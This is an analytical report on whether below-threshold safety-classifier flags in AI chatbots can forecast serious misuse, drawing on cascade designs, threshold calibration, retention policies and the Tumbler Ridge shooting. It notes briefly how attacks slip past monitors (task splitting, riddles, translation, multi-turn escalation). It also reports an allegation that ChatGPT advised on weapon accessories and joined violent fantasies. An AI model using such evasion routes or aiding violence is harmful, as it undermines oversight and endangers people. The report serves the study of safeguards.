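# Sub-threshold safety classifier flags as leading indicators of AI misuse

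## What is a sub-threshold flag, and what would make it a leading indicator?

Companies that offer AI chatbots to the public check conversations, mostly automatically, for signs of misuse such as attempts to build weapons, write malicious software or plan violence. A safety classifier, a model trained to recognise a given kind of misuse, scores each conversation. If the score or a reviewer's judgement of the case crosses a set threshold, the company may stop the response, close the account or, rarely, contact the police. A sub-threshold flag is a detection that is unusual enough to notice but falls below the threshold for one of those actions.

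Flags are much more common than serious incidents, which here means misuse that caused grave harm, or that investigators confirmed would have done so if nobody had stopped it. Airlines, chemical plants and nuclear operators also have many more small failures than large ones, and for decades they have collected reports of the small ones in the hope of anticipating the large ones. The best-known argument for this practice, an "accident pyramid" with many minor events beneath each major one, is disputed. Whether AI companies should treat sub-threshold flags the same way depends first on what a flag is, and the term covers several quite different things.

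### From a score to an action

A safety classifier takes in a conversation and outputs one or more numbers. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier that reads a user's request, with or without the assistant's response, and gives a score between 0 and 1 for each of the 14 categories of harm in its policy. Other classifiers use the chatbot's internal computations. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained "probes", small models that take as input the numbers the chatbot already computes while processing a prompt, so running them takes very little extra computation.

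The system acts only when a score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen; otherwise the conversation continues. Ovalle and colleagues start with a threshold of 0.5 and count a conversation as flagged if any of the 14 scores reaches it, but they advise companies to choose their own thresholds using a labelled sample of their own traffic.

Two measures describe how well a threshold works. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service in English and Ukrainian, uses both. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful cases but also flags more harmless ones. In an invented example with ten conversations, a company blocks responses that score 0.8 or higher and records anything that scores 0.5 or higher.

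| Conversation | In truth | Score | Blocked (0.8) | Recorded (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request for a nerve-agent recipe | Harmful | 0.96 | Yes | Yes |
| Request for software to lock a hospital's files | Harmful | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |
| Historian asks how armies made mustard gas | Harmless | 0.74 | No | Yes |
| Attack on a power company, split into small coding questions | Harmful | 0.67 | No | Yes |
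| Engineer tests the defences of her own network | Harmless | 0.63 | No | Yes |
| Novelist asks which poisons are hard to trace | Harmless | 0.56 | No | Yes |
| Reader asks about a gas attack in the news | Harmless | 0.44 | No | No |
| Request for a toxin recipe, put as a riddle | Harmful | 0.41 | No | No |
| Homework on nerve cells | Harmless | 0.11 | No | No |
| Bread recipe | Harmless | 0.02 | No | No |

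At a threshold of 0.8, the classifier flags two of the four harmful conversations and none of the six harmless ones, so recall is 50% and the false-positive rate is zero. At 0.5, recall rises to 75%, but the false-positive rate rises to 50%. Lowering the threshold to about 0.4 would also catch the riddle, but it would flag the newspaper reader too. The four conversations that score between 0.5 and 0.8 are sub-threshold flags because they fall below the blocking threshold, and one of them is a real attack. Real traffic is much less favourable than this example because far fewer than four in ten conversations are harmful.

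The same trade-off applies to real classifiers. When Ovalle and colleagues allowed theirs to flag at most 5% of safe items, it caught 78.6% of harmful requests, but only 61.1% of those about chemical weapons. They also found that large reasoning models, when asked for a verdict, tend to produce scores near 0 or 1, with few in between. One of these models almost matched their classifier at default settings but caught only 46.6% of harmful requests under the 5% limit. A company using such a model would see few scores just under any threshold, whatever its users were doing.

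Companies set the threshold partly according to which mistakes they most want to avoid. Kramár and colleagues chose theirs to minimise a weighted sum of missed misuse and false alarms, with the heaviest weight on false alarms over ordinary, harmless prompts. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) set a threshold so that the classifier would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. In one version of their system, a classifier that used less compute came first, and its flags only sent an exchange on for a closer look. Because nobody was refused at that stage, it could pass on about 10% of all traffic. On those figures, the system looks more closely at roughly a hundred exchanges for each one it refuses. Nearly all of the exchanges it passes on are therefore sub-threshold, and the system's designers choose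 how many to pass on.

Middling scores can still be useful. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on a probe, trusted it at the extremes, and sent only the prompts that scored in between to a full language model. Passing on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, although the error bars were wide. A middling score can therefore be a good reason to look at a prompt again, but that doesn't mean it forecasts anything.

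### Which threshold?

"Sub-threshold" means little without a specified threshold. Blocking a response, banning an account and referring a case to the police are separate decisions, and a case can fall short of each for different reasons.

When a score falls just under the blocking threshold, the response goes out and the user notices nothing. The company has only a number for how closely the text resembles a category of misuse, which is not a measure of harm. A score of 0.6 for chemical weapons may deserve more attention than 0.95 for petty fraud. This complicates the comparison with industrial safety, where a small leak is a small event. In the invented table, the attack on the power company is a major event with a moderate score.

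A blocked attempt that doesn't lead to a ban is a different kind of evidence, because the score did cross the blocking threshold and the user saw a refusal. The account stays open, so the user's next actions add information that no single score contains. A student may drop the subject, while someone more determined may reword the request five times.

An account can also be well over the threshold for a ban but under the threshold for referral to the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes trained staff who assess flagged accounts in context and may dismiss a case as low risk, escalate it or ban the user. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". When the company bans a user without notifying the police, a person has already confirmed the violation, but it is still uncertain what the user will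 do outside the platform, which the company mostly cannot see.

These groups differ in size and in the quality of the evidence behind them. If banned accounts predicted violence well, we could infer very little from that about scores of 0.6.

### Near misses and precursors

In this report, a "near miss", a term borrowed from industrial safety, is an event that could have caused harm but did not, through chance or because a barrier held. A barrier is anything that stops a sequence of events from ending in harm, such as a refusal, a block, a ban, or the person's lack of skill. The term is not used consistently in industry. According to OSHwiki, the encyclopaedia of the EU's workplace safety agency, the international workplace standard ISO 45001 defines a near miss as any incident that could have injured someone but did not. Some researchers also include unsafe acts and conditions that have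 not yet led to an incident.

A precursor is an event or condition that forms part of the path to a serious incident and can be observed beforehand. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) uses a deliberately broad definition, "the conditions, events, and sequences that precede and lead up to accidents". The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) is much stricter. It counts a fault at a reactor as a precursor only if the calculated probability that the fault leads to core damage is at least one in a million. That calculation requires a model of how faults lead to core damage, and classifier scores come with no equivalent model of how a serious incident develops.

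Near misses and precursors overlap but are not the same. When a chatbot refuses to help with a poisoning, the attempt is a near miss at most if the user gives up, but a precursor if the user finds the recipe elsewhere and carries on. The company may never learn that the user carried on.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compared official and independent definitions of an AI incident and found that some include near misses, while others, including the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident", mainly cover harm that occurred. The paper also reports that AI has no widely adopted system for monitoring near misses like those in mature high-risk fields.

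A sub-threshold flag may or may not be a near miss, depending on what produced it. It may come from a harmless message, like the novelist's question about poisons, in which case there was no hazard to escape. This is a particular problem with cyberattacks because, as Kramár and colleagues point out, harmful requests look very much like the ordinary work of people who defend networks. The flag may come from a failed attempt, which fits the definition best, but how near the miss was depends on the barriers that remained. A teenager with no laboratory and a trained chemist with the ingredients at home can type the same sentence and get the same score. Or the flag may come from a real attack that the classifier under-scored. In that case no barrier held at that point and the user has the answer, so it was not a near miss.

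The difficulty is smaller in aviation. The National Academy of Engineering notes that the industry has a shared understanding of a near miss, and the standard example is two aircraft that nearly collide. People can see how close the aircraft came. A score of 0.67 doesn't show how close a case came to harm, and telling which of these cases produced it takes a human reviewer or knowledge of what happened afterwards.

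### Leading and lagging indicators

A leading indicator is a measurement that helps predict later incidents, while a lagging indicator counts incidents that have already happened. The distinction is hard to apply in practice. *Developing process safety indicators* (2006), an influential guide for the chemical industry from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives each safety barrier its own leading and lagging indicators. Routine checks that the barrier works as intended supply the leading indicator, and failures revealed by an adverse event supply the lagging one, even if nobody was hurt. HSE therefore treats a near miss as a lagging indicator of the barrier that failed.

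Hopkins (2009) critiqued this literature in *Thinking about process safety indicators* and concluded that lead and lag are relative terms and that the HSE guide sorts indicators in three incompatible ways. For example, an alarm that fails during a test is a leading indicator under HSE's formal definition and a lagging indicator under another of its descriptions. The same ambiguity arises with chatbots. Suppose a user talks the model into answering a dangerous question and a classifier then blocks the answer. The event is a lagging indicator of the model's training to refuse, because that training has failed. It might also be a leading indicator of serious incidents, if such failures tend to come before them.

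Hopkins thought it more useful to ask whether the events happen often enough to form a rate. A single plant may go years without a death, so its death rate is almost no help in judging its safety, but leaks may be common enough to chart. He cautioned that a rare event can still be a warning. Before the explosion at the Esso gas plant at Longford, Australia, managers should have acted on an episode of very low temperature, even though such an event was too unusual to serve as an indicator. Similarly, an AI company may need to respond immediately to a single alarming conversation that has no statistical value. Flags that are too weak to serve as warnings about individual people could still contribute to a useful rate.

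### Three uses

A company could try to get three different things out of its sub-threshold flags, and the demands on the signal are different each time.

Sub-threshold flags could be used to estimate whether a particular user is more likely than others to go on to serious misuse. They would then have to distinguish between individuals, because someone wrongly flagged may lose access or be visited by the police. They would also have to be reliable across the variety of people who ask alarming questions for good reasons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that monitoring users helps developers cut off malicious ones, but that enforcement can also hinder useful safety research and some misuse is hard to detect. For example, a user can avoid detection by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces.

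Individual classifier errors matter less when the company tracks a trend across all users. If the classifier wrongly flags the same share of harmless conversations every month, a large enough rise in attacks can still stand out from the false alarms in the total. The National Academy of Engineering's committee saw this as one of the main attractions of precursors, which occur much more often than accidents and so can reveal a change in safety when accident data are sparse or absent. For the trend to be meaningful, the company needs to divide the count by exposure, such as the number of conversations or some other measure of activity, and either keep the classifier and thresholds fixed or correct for changes. In the invented table, raising the recording threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the sub-threshold flags from four to three even though users' behavior is the same.

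The remaining use is to check which safeguards held, which failed, and whether any are getting worse. For this, a company needs the truth about each case and a record of what stopped it, because a fall in flags could mean that attacks have become rarer or that the classifier has stopped recognising them. It does not need to predict what the user will do. Test attacks help because the right answer is known in advance. If more of them begin to score below the blocking threshold, the safeguard has weakened, regardless of who is using the chatbot. A single case can also expose a weakness that nobody had thought of, which a trend line cannot do. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses as limited, so this use may have value even if flags don't predict what people will do.

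Sub-threshold flags are a leading indicator of serious incidents only if forecasts that use them are more accurate than forecasts based on everything else the company already knows. The improvement must also come early enough for someone to act on it.

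## What do AI providers do with sub-threshold flags today?

AI companies already use sub-threshold flags, mostly to decide which conversations to check again and how cautiously the chatbot should answer. No company has published a complete account of its system, but Anthropic and Google have described their automated checks in some detail, and OpenAI has described what happens once a person gets involved.

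### From a cheap check to a ban

Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a second language model as capable as the chatbot could double the cost of running the service. Companies avoid this cost with a cascade, a cheap classifier backed by a more expensive one.

Cunningham and colleagues' final system at Anthropic is meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A probe scores each exchange while Claude is still writing its answer, averaging over recent words so that a single odd word is unlikely to trigger it. If the average passes an escalation threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, a small Claude model trained for this task. It then combines the two scores and stops the response if the result exceeds the blocking threshold.

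Anthropic tried this on real traffic in December 2025 in a "shadow deployment", in which a system typically records its decisions without enforcing them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the refusal rate was 0.05%. At those rates, about 5,500 of every 100,000 exchanges would get a second check and 50 would be refused. In the design that Cunningham and colleagues describe, nothing happens after the second check to the other 5,450, which fall short of the blocking threshold.

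The system still uses the probe's score after it has triggered the second check. It adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the separate classifier's score, with both in log-odds, a scale on which 0 means a 50% probability. Suppose the probe gives an exchange a score of 1 (73%). If the separate classifier gives it −3 (5%), the combined score is −0.8 (31%). If the separate classifier gives it 2 (88%), the combined score is 1.45 (81%). These percentages are classifier outputs, not measured frequencies of misuse. Cunningham and colleagues found that the combination let fewer attacks through than either classifier alone, apparently because the two tend to make different mistakes.

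Google's cascade sends a prompt to a language model only when a probe gives it a middling score, and then uses the language model's classification instead of the probe's. When Kramár and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash as the language model, the cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Sending more prompts to the language model eventually made the results worse, so widening the range of scores that trigger this second check is not always safer.

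OpenAI's cascade for biological risks begins with a simpler classifier, which determines only whether a conversation is about biology, according to Cunningham and colleagues. That classifier would flag a student's homework on cell division, whereas Anthropic trained its probe to look for attempts to extract harmful information. The total number of first-stage flags from the two companies would therefore mean very little.

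Human review comes later and covers far fewer conversations. OpenAI finds cases for its reviewers with several automated tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal material. Reviewers look at the flagged conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's behavior over time. If they decide to ban the user, OpenAI may also close the user's other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. Cases that suggest serious harm outside the platform get a more thorough investigation using structured criteria.

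A reviewer who looks at behavior over time can consider earlier sub-threshold flags if the company has kept them. In its description, OpenAI does not say whether a case that one reviewer dismissed makes the next flag on the same account more serious. It also does not say how many flags go to human reviewers or how many of those they dismiss.

Which cases a person reads probably also depends partly on the number of reviewers. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* describes a "small team" that reviews conversations in which users appear to be planning to harm others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group cannot keep up with the disturbing content among millions of messages. If so, the number of reviewed cases is a poor measure of how much misuse there is.

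### How companies set the thresholds

Companies set the escalation and blocking thresholds differently because the two serve different purposes. In an earlier version of the Anthropic system, Cunningham and colleagues based the blocking threshold on the refusal rate for ordinary conversations, but set the escalation threshold low enough to escalate the vast majority of attacks their own testers had written. The number of exchanges the cascade escalates therefore depends on what the testers' attacks looked like.

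Kramár and colleagues chose Google's threshold using a weighted sum of error rates, with weights of 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks, and 2 for false alarms on harmless cybersecurity questions. One extra percentage point of false alarms on ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. They justified these weights by saying that real attacks are very rare in normal traffic.

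The probe selected for further tests wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attacks and 26% of attacks that began innocently and became malicious over several turns. Because these missed attacks scored below the threshold, a company has some reason to look at sub-threshold scores, although real attacks could still be a tiny share of them.

Long sessions make calibration harder, because every additional message is another chance for a false alarm. Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI, which develops the language model Beam, tackled this problem in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026). Their probe scores every token (a word or part of a word) while Beam works as an agent, running commands and using software tools. To train and test the probe, they had a language model split each recorded session, or "trace", into chunks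 that each contain a distinct request, action or explanation, and label each one harmful or harmless.

They calibrated the probe in two steps. First, they set separate thresholds for users' requests and the model's own work so that the probe flagged 1% or 5% of the harmless chunks of each kind. Then they moved both thresholds by the same amount until it flagged at most 1% or 5% of harmless traces.

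The second step matters because a threshold that looks strict for a single chunk can interrupt a lot of legitimate work. If a harmless session has 20 chunks and the probe wrongly flags 1% of chunks independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. At 5% per chunk, it is about 64%. Errors within a session are probably not independent, so the true figures would differ.

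With thresholds set to limit false positives to 5% of harmless traces, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks in the main test. The false-positive rate at those thresholds depended heavily on what people were doing. The probe flagged 5.44% of harmless traces in the deliberately challenging main test set and 5.73% of a separate set of harmless cybersecurity questions, but 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions.

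This roughly tenfold difference makes raw counts an unreliable way to track trends. A company's flags could rise sharply with no change in misuse if it gained many customers who work in network defense, or if sessions grew longer. Anthropic's figures also show that a rate set on one collection of conversations doesn't carry over to another. One of its classifiers, calibrated to refuse 0.1% of conversations in a public collection, refused 0.038% of production traffic.

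### Safety summaries

OpenAI also uses weak signals to change how ChatGPT answers. By October 2025, it had a "real-time router" for sensitive conversations (*Keeping users safe in the age of AI*, 2025). In May 2026, it introduced a way to carry such signals from one conversation to the next.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) calls these records "safety summaries". A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short, factual notes about things a user said earlier that may matter in a rare, high-risk situation. The notes cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, and OpenAI says it may later explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity.

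Suppose a user writes on Monday about wanting to hurt a colleague, then asks in a new chat on Thursday which parts of an office building usually have no cameras. The second question alone could come from someone planning a security upgrade. A note about Monday's conversation gives ChatGPT a reason to refuse the details, try to calm the situation or suggest a safer alternative, even if neither conversation crosses the ban threshold.

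OpenAI says it keeps the summaries "only for a limited time" but does not say how long. ChatGPT is supposed to use them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern, not to personalise its answers generally. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a summary, how much earlier context to include and how long the model should consider it.

The company tested the updates on conversations designed to resemble high-risk situations and measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response.

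| Test | Harm to others | Suicide and self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Risk emerges within one long conversation | 16% improvement | 50% improvement |
| Risk emerges across conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 52% improvement | 39% improvement |

These results are hard to interpret because OpenAI does not give the starting rates. If the improvements are relative, 52% could mean a rise from 25% to 38% or from 60% to 91%. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries scored an average of 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. A summary that wrongly records a threat might make ChatGPT treat an innocent user as suspicious in a later conversation. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found no meaningful user preference between answers with and without the summaries.

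These tests measure how ChatGPT responds, not whether the signals predict harm. The testers wrote scenarios in which the danger was real, so a cautious answer was correct. Among real users, most people who write something angry about a colleague may never hurt anyone, and the tests don't estimate how many do. The summaries could still be worthwhile. A somewhat more cautious answer harms an innocent user much less than a ban or a visit from the police, so a company can reasonably give one on weaker evidence.

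### Ending chats and pausing accounts

OpenAI announced stronger measures on October 30, 2026, and *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they would begin rolling out within weeks. *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be more conservative about sharing information that someone could misuse when recent chats show warning signs of possible violence. OpenAI is also working to apply those stricter limits to users it predicts are under 18, even if their chats show no violent intent, so the limits would no longer depend on a flag for these users.

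ChatGPT will also be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems to be fixating on violence or seriously harming someone. If it ends several chats for this reason, OpenAI may temporarily pause the account. OpenAI announced these changes as AI companies faced growing scrutiny over their role in detecting threats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). Two weeks later, OpenAI announced interventions against child sexual abuse that "interrupt harmful behavior and point people toward help" (*Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*).

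Under the pause rule, a user can temporarily lose access after several ended chats, even if none of them meets the ban threshold. This seems sensible if people who repeatedly return to violent subjects are more dangerous than people who raise them once. But a crime novelist, or someone with intrusive thoughts who is frightened of acting on them, may keep returning to these subjects without being dangerous. OpenAI has not published evidence on how often people in either group would trigger the rule.

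OpenAI has not defined "warning signs". According to Bot Mutiny, the company says it is still working on "how to recognize warning signs reliably and determine when and how to intervene". It has announced that it made more than 200 police referrals in the third quarter of 2026, but has not said how many chats it ended or accounts it paused.

Interventions like these will also make the signals harder to evaluate. If a user does nothing violent after ChatGPT ends a chat, the warning may have been false, the interruption may have helped, or the person may have moved to another service. OpenAI usually cannot tell which from its own logs.

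### What companies keep

To find out whether flags come before serious misuse, a company must keep records long enough to connect the two. Companies' published retention terms differed widely in 2025. Anthropic's consumer terms allowed it to keep conversations that its classifiers flagged as violations for up to two years, and their classification scores for up to seven. After two years, Anthropic might have a score without the text behind it, so it could not rescore the conversation with a newer classifier. The terms did not provide for keeping records of conversations with middling scores as long, though a fair comparison would need those too.

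OpenAI's default retention period for business customers who build on its models was much shorter. It kept abuse-monitoring logs, which could include prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days unless the law required longer. Google kept prompts and responses from the equivalent Gemini service for 55 days to monitor abuse. If human reviewers had seen a conversation from its consumer app, Google could keep it for up to three years, but disconnected from the user's account. Google could then study the conversation's content but not use it to follow what that person did next.

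There are good privacy reasons not to keep a record of every odd question for years, but short retention also limits what a company can learn. If someone asks about explosives in January and carries out an attack in June, a company that deletes its logs after 30 days can't use them to check whether the January conversation was a warning.

Companies can study how people use a chatbot without following individuals. Clio, a system Anthropic described in December 2024, uses Claude to summarise conversations, leaving out identifying details. It groups similar summaries, and Claude then describes each group. To protect privacy, Clio drops groups that are too small, and analysts can look at the rest.

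Anthropic has used Clio to check its safety classifiers by looking for groups of conversations on which the classifiers and Clio disagreed. The classifiers sometimes missed harmful material when a user asked Claude to translate it. They also wrongly flagged job applicants' own CVs and fights in *Dungeons & Dragons*. Findings like these help a company repair its safeguards, and similar groupings could show whether a kind of request is becoming more common. Neither shows whether the people making the requests go on to cause harm.

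No AI provider is known to have published a test of whether sub-threshold flags predict serious misuse. The published evaluations compare classifier scores with labels on the same text, count the test attacks that get through, or grade the chatbot's answers. A test of prediction would have to compare flags recorded at one time with what the same users, or users as a whole, did later. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, with anonymised examples and "relevant data", but it has not said that the report will include such a test.

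## What does the flag before the Tumbler Ridge shooting show?

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 others in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in western Canada, then killed herself. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI had flagged and banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police. To judge whether the flag could have looked like as clear a warning in June as it does in hindsight, we would need to know how many other people OpenAI was flagging for similar reasons and what they went on to do.

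### From the first flag to the attack

OpenAI's vice president of global policy described the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26, 2026 (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to refer the account to the police. OpenAI banned the account for breaking the rules but made no referral because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

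OpenAI employees who had seen the same evidence disagreed about what it meant. TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that staff discussed contacting Canadian police about the chats, which described gun violence. According to The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*, several employees urged senior leaders to contact the police, and some thought the user intended to commit real violence.

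The account met OpenAI's threshold for a ban but not its threshold for referral to the police. Because the flag was sub-threshold only for referral, the case provides very little evidence about conversations that score just under a blocking threshold or that a reviewer dismisses.

After the ban, she used ChatGPT through a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who open new accounts, but it missed hers. The company found the account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police. *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons* (Joveski, 2026) describes a media report alleging that ChatGPT advised her on 3D-printed weapon accessories and joined in violent fantasies in the months before the attack. If the allegation is true and those chats took place on the second account, some of the most useful warnings came after the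 ban, from an account OpenAI had not connected to her.

There were also warning signs outside ChatGPT. TechCrunch reports that the shooter had apparently made a game simulating a mass shooting at a mall on Roblox, an online platform popular with children, and had posted about guns on Reddit. Local police already knew of her because they had been called to her family's home after she started a fire while on drugs. Neither OpenAI nor the police had both her chats and her police history.

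### Would OpenAI refer the account today?

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account if it were discovered under the company's current criteria. Reviewers can now refer a user who has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. Mental health and behavioral experts also help with difficult cases.

OpenAI made this judgement knowing what the user later did. A more informative test would have reviewers apply the new criteria to every account that OpenAI banned for violence in June 2025, without knowing which one was the attacker's. They might pick out only a handful of accounts besides hers, or several hundred. O'Leary does not say how many other banned accounts would meet the new criteria.

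O'Leary wrote that OpenAI began working with experts on the criteria "several months ago", which would put the start of that work before the attack. She does not say whether OpenAI reviewed older bans as the criteria changed. If a company applies looser criteria only to new cases, it will miss any earlier cases that would now qualify.

Both versions of the criteria refer to imminent violence, which fits poorly with early warning. In June 2025 the attack was about eight months away, so a reviewer could have judged correctly that nothing was imminent. Eight months would be a very useful lead time for a leading indicator, but under a referral rule based on imminence it is a reason not to refer the case.

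### What courts and police have established

In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", according to Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late*. Days later, families of people killed and injured filed seven lawsuits in federal court in San Francisco. Michigan Public (2026) reports the claim that OpenAI's system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning". That phrase may only be the name of a category that also covers much milder conversations, rather than a finding that the user was planning an attack. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports that another thirty complaints followed in September.

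The courts have so far dealt with preliminary matters. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of the shooter's chats with narrow redactions and set a date of December 8 (Faisal, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*, 2026). OpenAI then asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits, arguing that it does not have the "special duty to warn" that a psychotherapist has when a patient threatens an identifiable person (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits*, 2026).

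No court, inquiry or police force is known to have determined whether a referral in June 2025 would have prevented the attack. *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* (Hitchins, 2026) reports that Canadian police described their investigation as "active and ongoing" in July. In September, OpenAI argued that the lawsuits belonged in Canada, partly because they would overlap with the country's "ongoing examination of its own institutions and policy choices" (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

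### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

The Tumbler Ridge case shows that a company can flag a future attacker months in advance. A system's recall is the share of future attackers it flags. A reviewer deciding whether to call the police needs to know the system's positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged people who will attack. This can be low even when recall is high.

News coverage makes the two easy to confuse. After an attack, journalists and lawyers look for the attacker's account, but people whom OpenAI banned in the same month as the attacker and who never hurt anyone rarely get coverage. One well-known case also gives a poor estimate of recall, because attackers whom the system never flagged attract less attention as examples of a missed warning.

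Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 5, for example, is the same as odds of 1 to 4. For a flag, the rule is:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × (recall ÷ false-positive rate)

The odds before the flag come from the base rate, the share of all accounts that belong to future attackers. The fraction in brackets measures how much more often the system flags future attackers than other users.

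Suppose a chatbot has 100 million accounts, and 50 of them belong to people who will carry out an attack in the next year. The system flags 60% of those 50 accounts and 0.1% of the rest. These numbers are invented for illustration.

Before any flag, the odds that a given account belongs to an attacker are about 1 to 2 million. The system flags 60% of attackers and 0.1% of other people, so a flag multiplies those odds by 600, to about 1 to 3,300. Counting people gives the same answer, since the system flags 30 of the 50 attackers and about 100,000 others.

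Now suppose human reviewers look at all the flagged accounts and keep half of the attackers but only 1% of the others. Their review multiplies the odds by 50, to about 15 in 1,000.

| Group | Future attackers | Other people | Chance that a member will attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 50 | 99,999,950 | 1 in 2 million |
| Flagged by the system | 30 | About 100,000 | 1 in 3,300 |
| Kept after human review | 15 | About 1,000 | 1.5% |

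After both steps, a person in the final group is about 30,000 times as likely to attack as an average user, yet more than 98% of the people in the group are harmless. The review also excluded half of the attackers the system had flagged.

The false-positive rate in this example is optimistic. Google's probe for cyberattacks, described in the previous section, wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts, and an account with hundreds of prompts has many chances to trigger a false alarm. With recall still at 60%, the system would have to flag fewer than about one in 3.3 million harmless users for a flagged person to be more likely than not to attack. At the example's original false-positive rate, even with 500 attackers instead of 50, only about one flagged person in 330 would attack.

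People had already reviewed the Tumbler Ridge account and OpenAI had banned it, so it belongs nearer the bottom of the table than the middle. For accounts like it, the chance of an attack could be much higher or lower than 1.5%. To calculate that chance, we would need to know how many accounts OpenAI banned for similar conversations and what their users did afterwards, although a ban may itself change what a user does. Edelson, a law firm suing OpenAI over other deaths, asks in *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* how many similar situations the company knew about. The firm suspects concealment, but that number is also needed to calculate the chance of an attack.

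In its defence, OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT had refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. OpenAI presents this as evidence that its safeguards worked, but it could equally be evidence that a very persistent user gave the company plenty of warning. The refusal count is a strong signal only if few other users, including people who write violent fiction, get that many refusals. The refusals also came from an unknown mix of dates and accounts, so they don't show how many OpenAI's reviewers could have seen in June 2025.

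### How sure should a company be before it acts?

A 1.5% chance of a mass shooting is much too high to ignore, but at that rate a referral would almost certainly concern someone harmless. A standard rule from decision theory can help in deciding whether to refer.

Let p be the probability that the person is dangerous. Let B be the benefit of acting if they are, and C the cost of acting if they are not, both compared with doing nothing. Acting gives an expected benefit of p × B and an expected cost of (1 − p) × C. It is worthwhile when

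p × B > (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + B)

If acting against a harmless person does as much harm as acting against a dangerous one does good, the company should act when the person is more likely than not to be dangerous. If the good is 99 times the harm, it should act when the probability that the person is dangerous is above 1%.

The benefit of acting on a flag depends on how bad the attack would be and how likely the action is to prevent it. Suppose a needlessly cautious reply does one unit of harm by annoying the user, and an attack does a million. A cautious reply might prevent only one attack in 200, because a determined attacker can look elsewhere. A police referral might prevent one in 20, but a mistaken referral might do 2,000 units of harm through fear, disruption and lost trust.

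| Action | Cost if the person is harmless (C) | Benefit if dangerous (B) | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| More cautious reply | 1 | 5,000 | 0.02% |
| Police referral | 2,000 | 50,000 | 3.8% |

With these invented values, the company should reply more cautiously to everyone the system flags, since their 0.03% chance of attacking is above 0.02%. It should not refer the reviewed group to the police, because their 1.5% chance is too low for that. The same evidence can justify a cautious reply but not a police referral, so using a single "danger threshold" for both would be a mistake.

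OpenAI's policies roughly follow this pattern. Safety summaries and warning signs in recent chats can make ChatGPT more careful at a much lower level of suspicion than a referral requires. Some restrictions need no suspicion at all. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI's new limits on details of past mass attacks, such as how the attackers obtained their weapons, apply regardless of a user's age or reason for asking. That makes sense if the information has little value for most people who ask for it, though historians and researchers may disagree.

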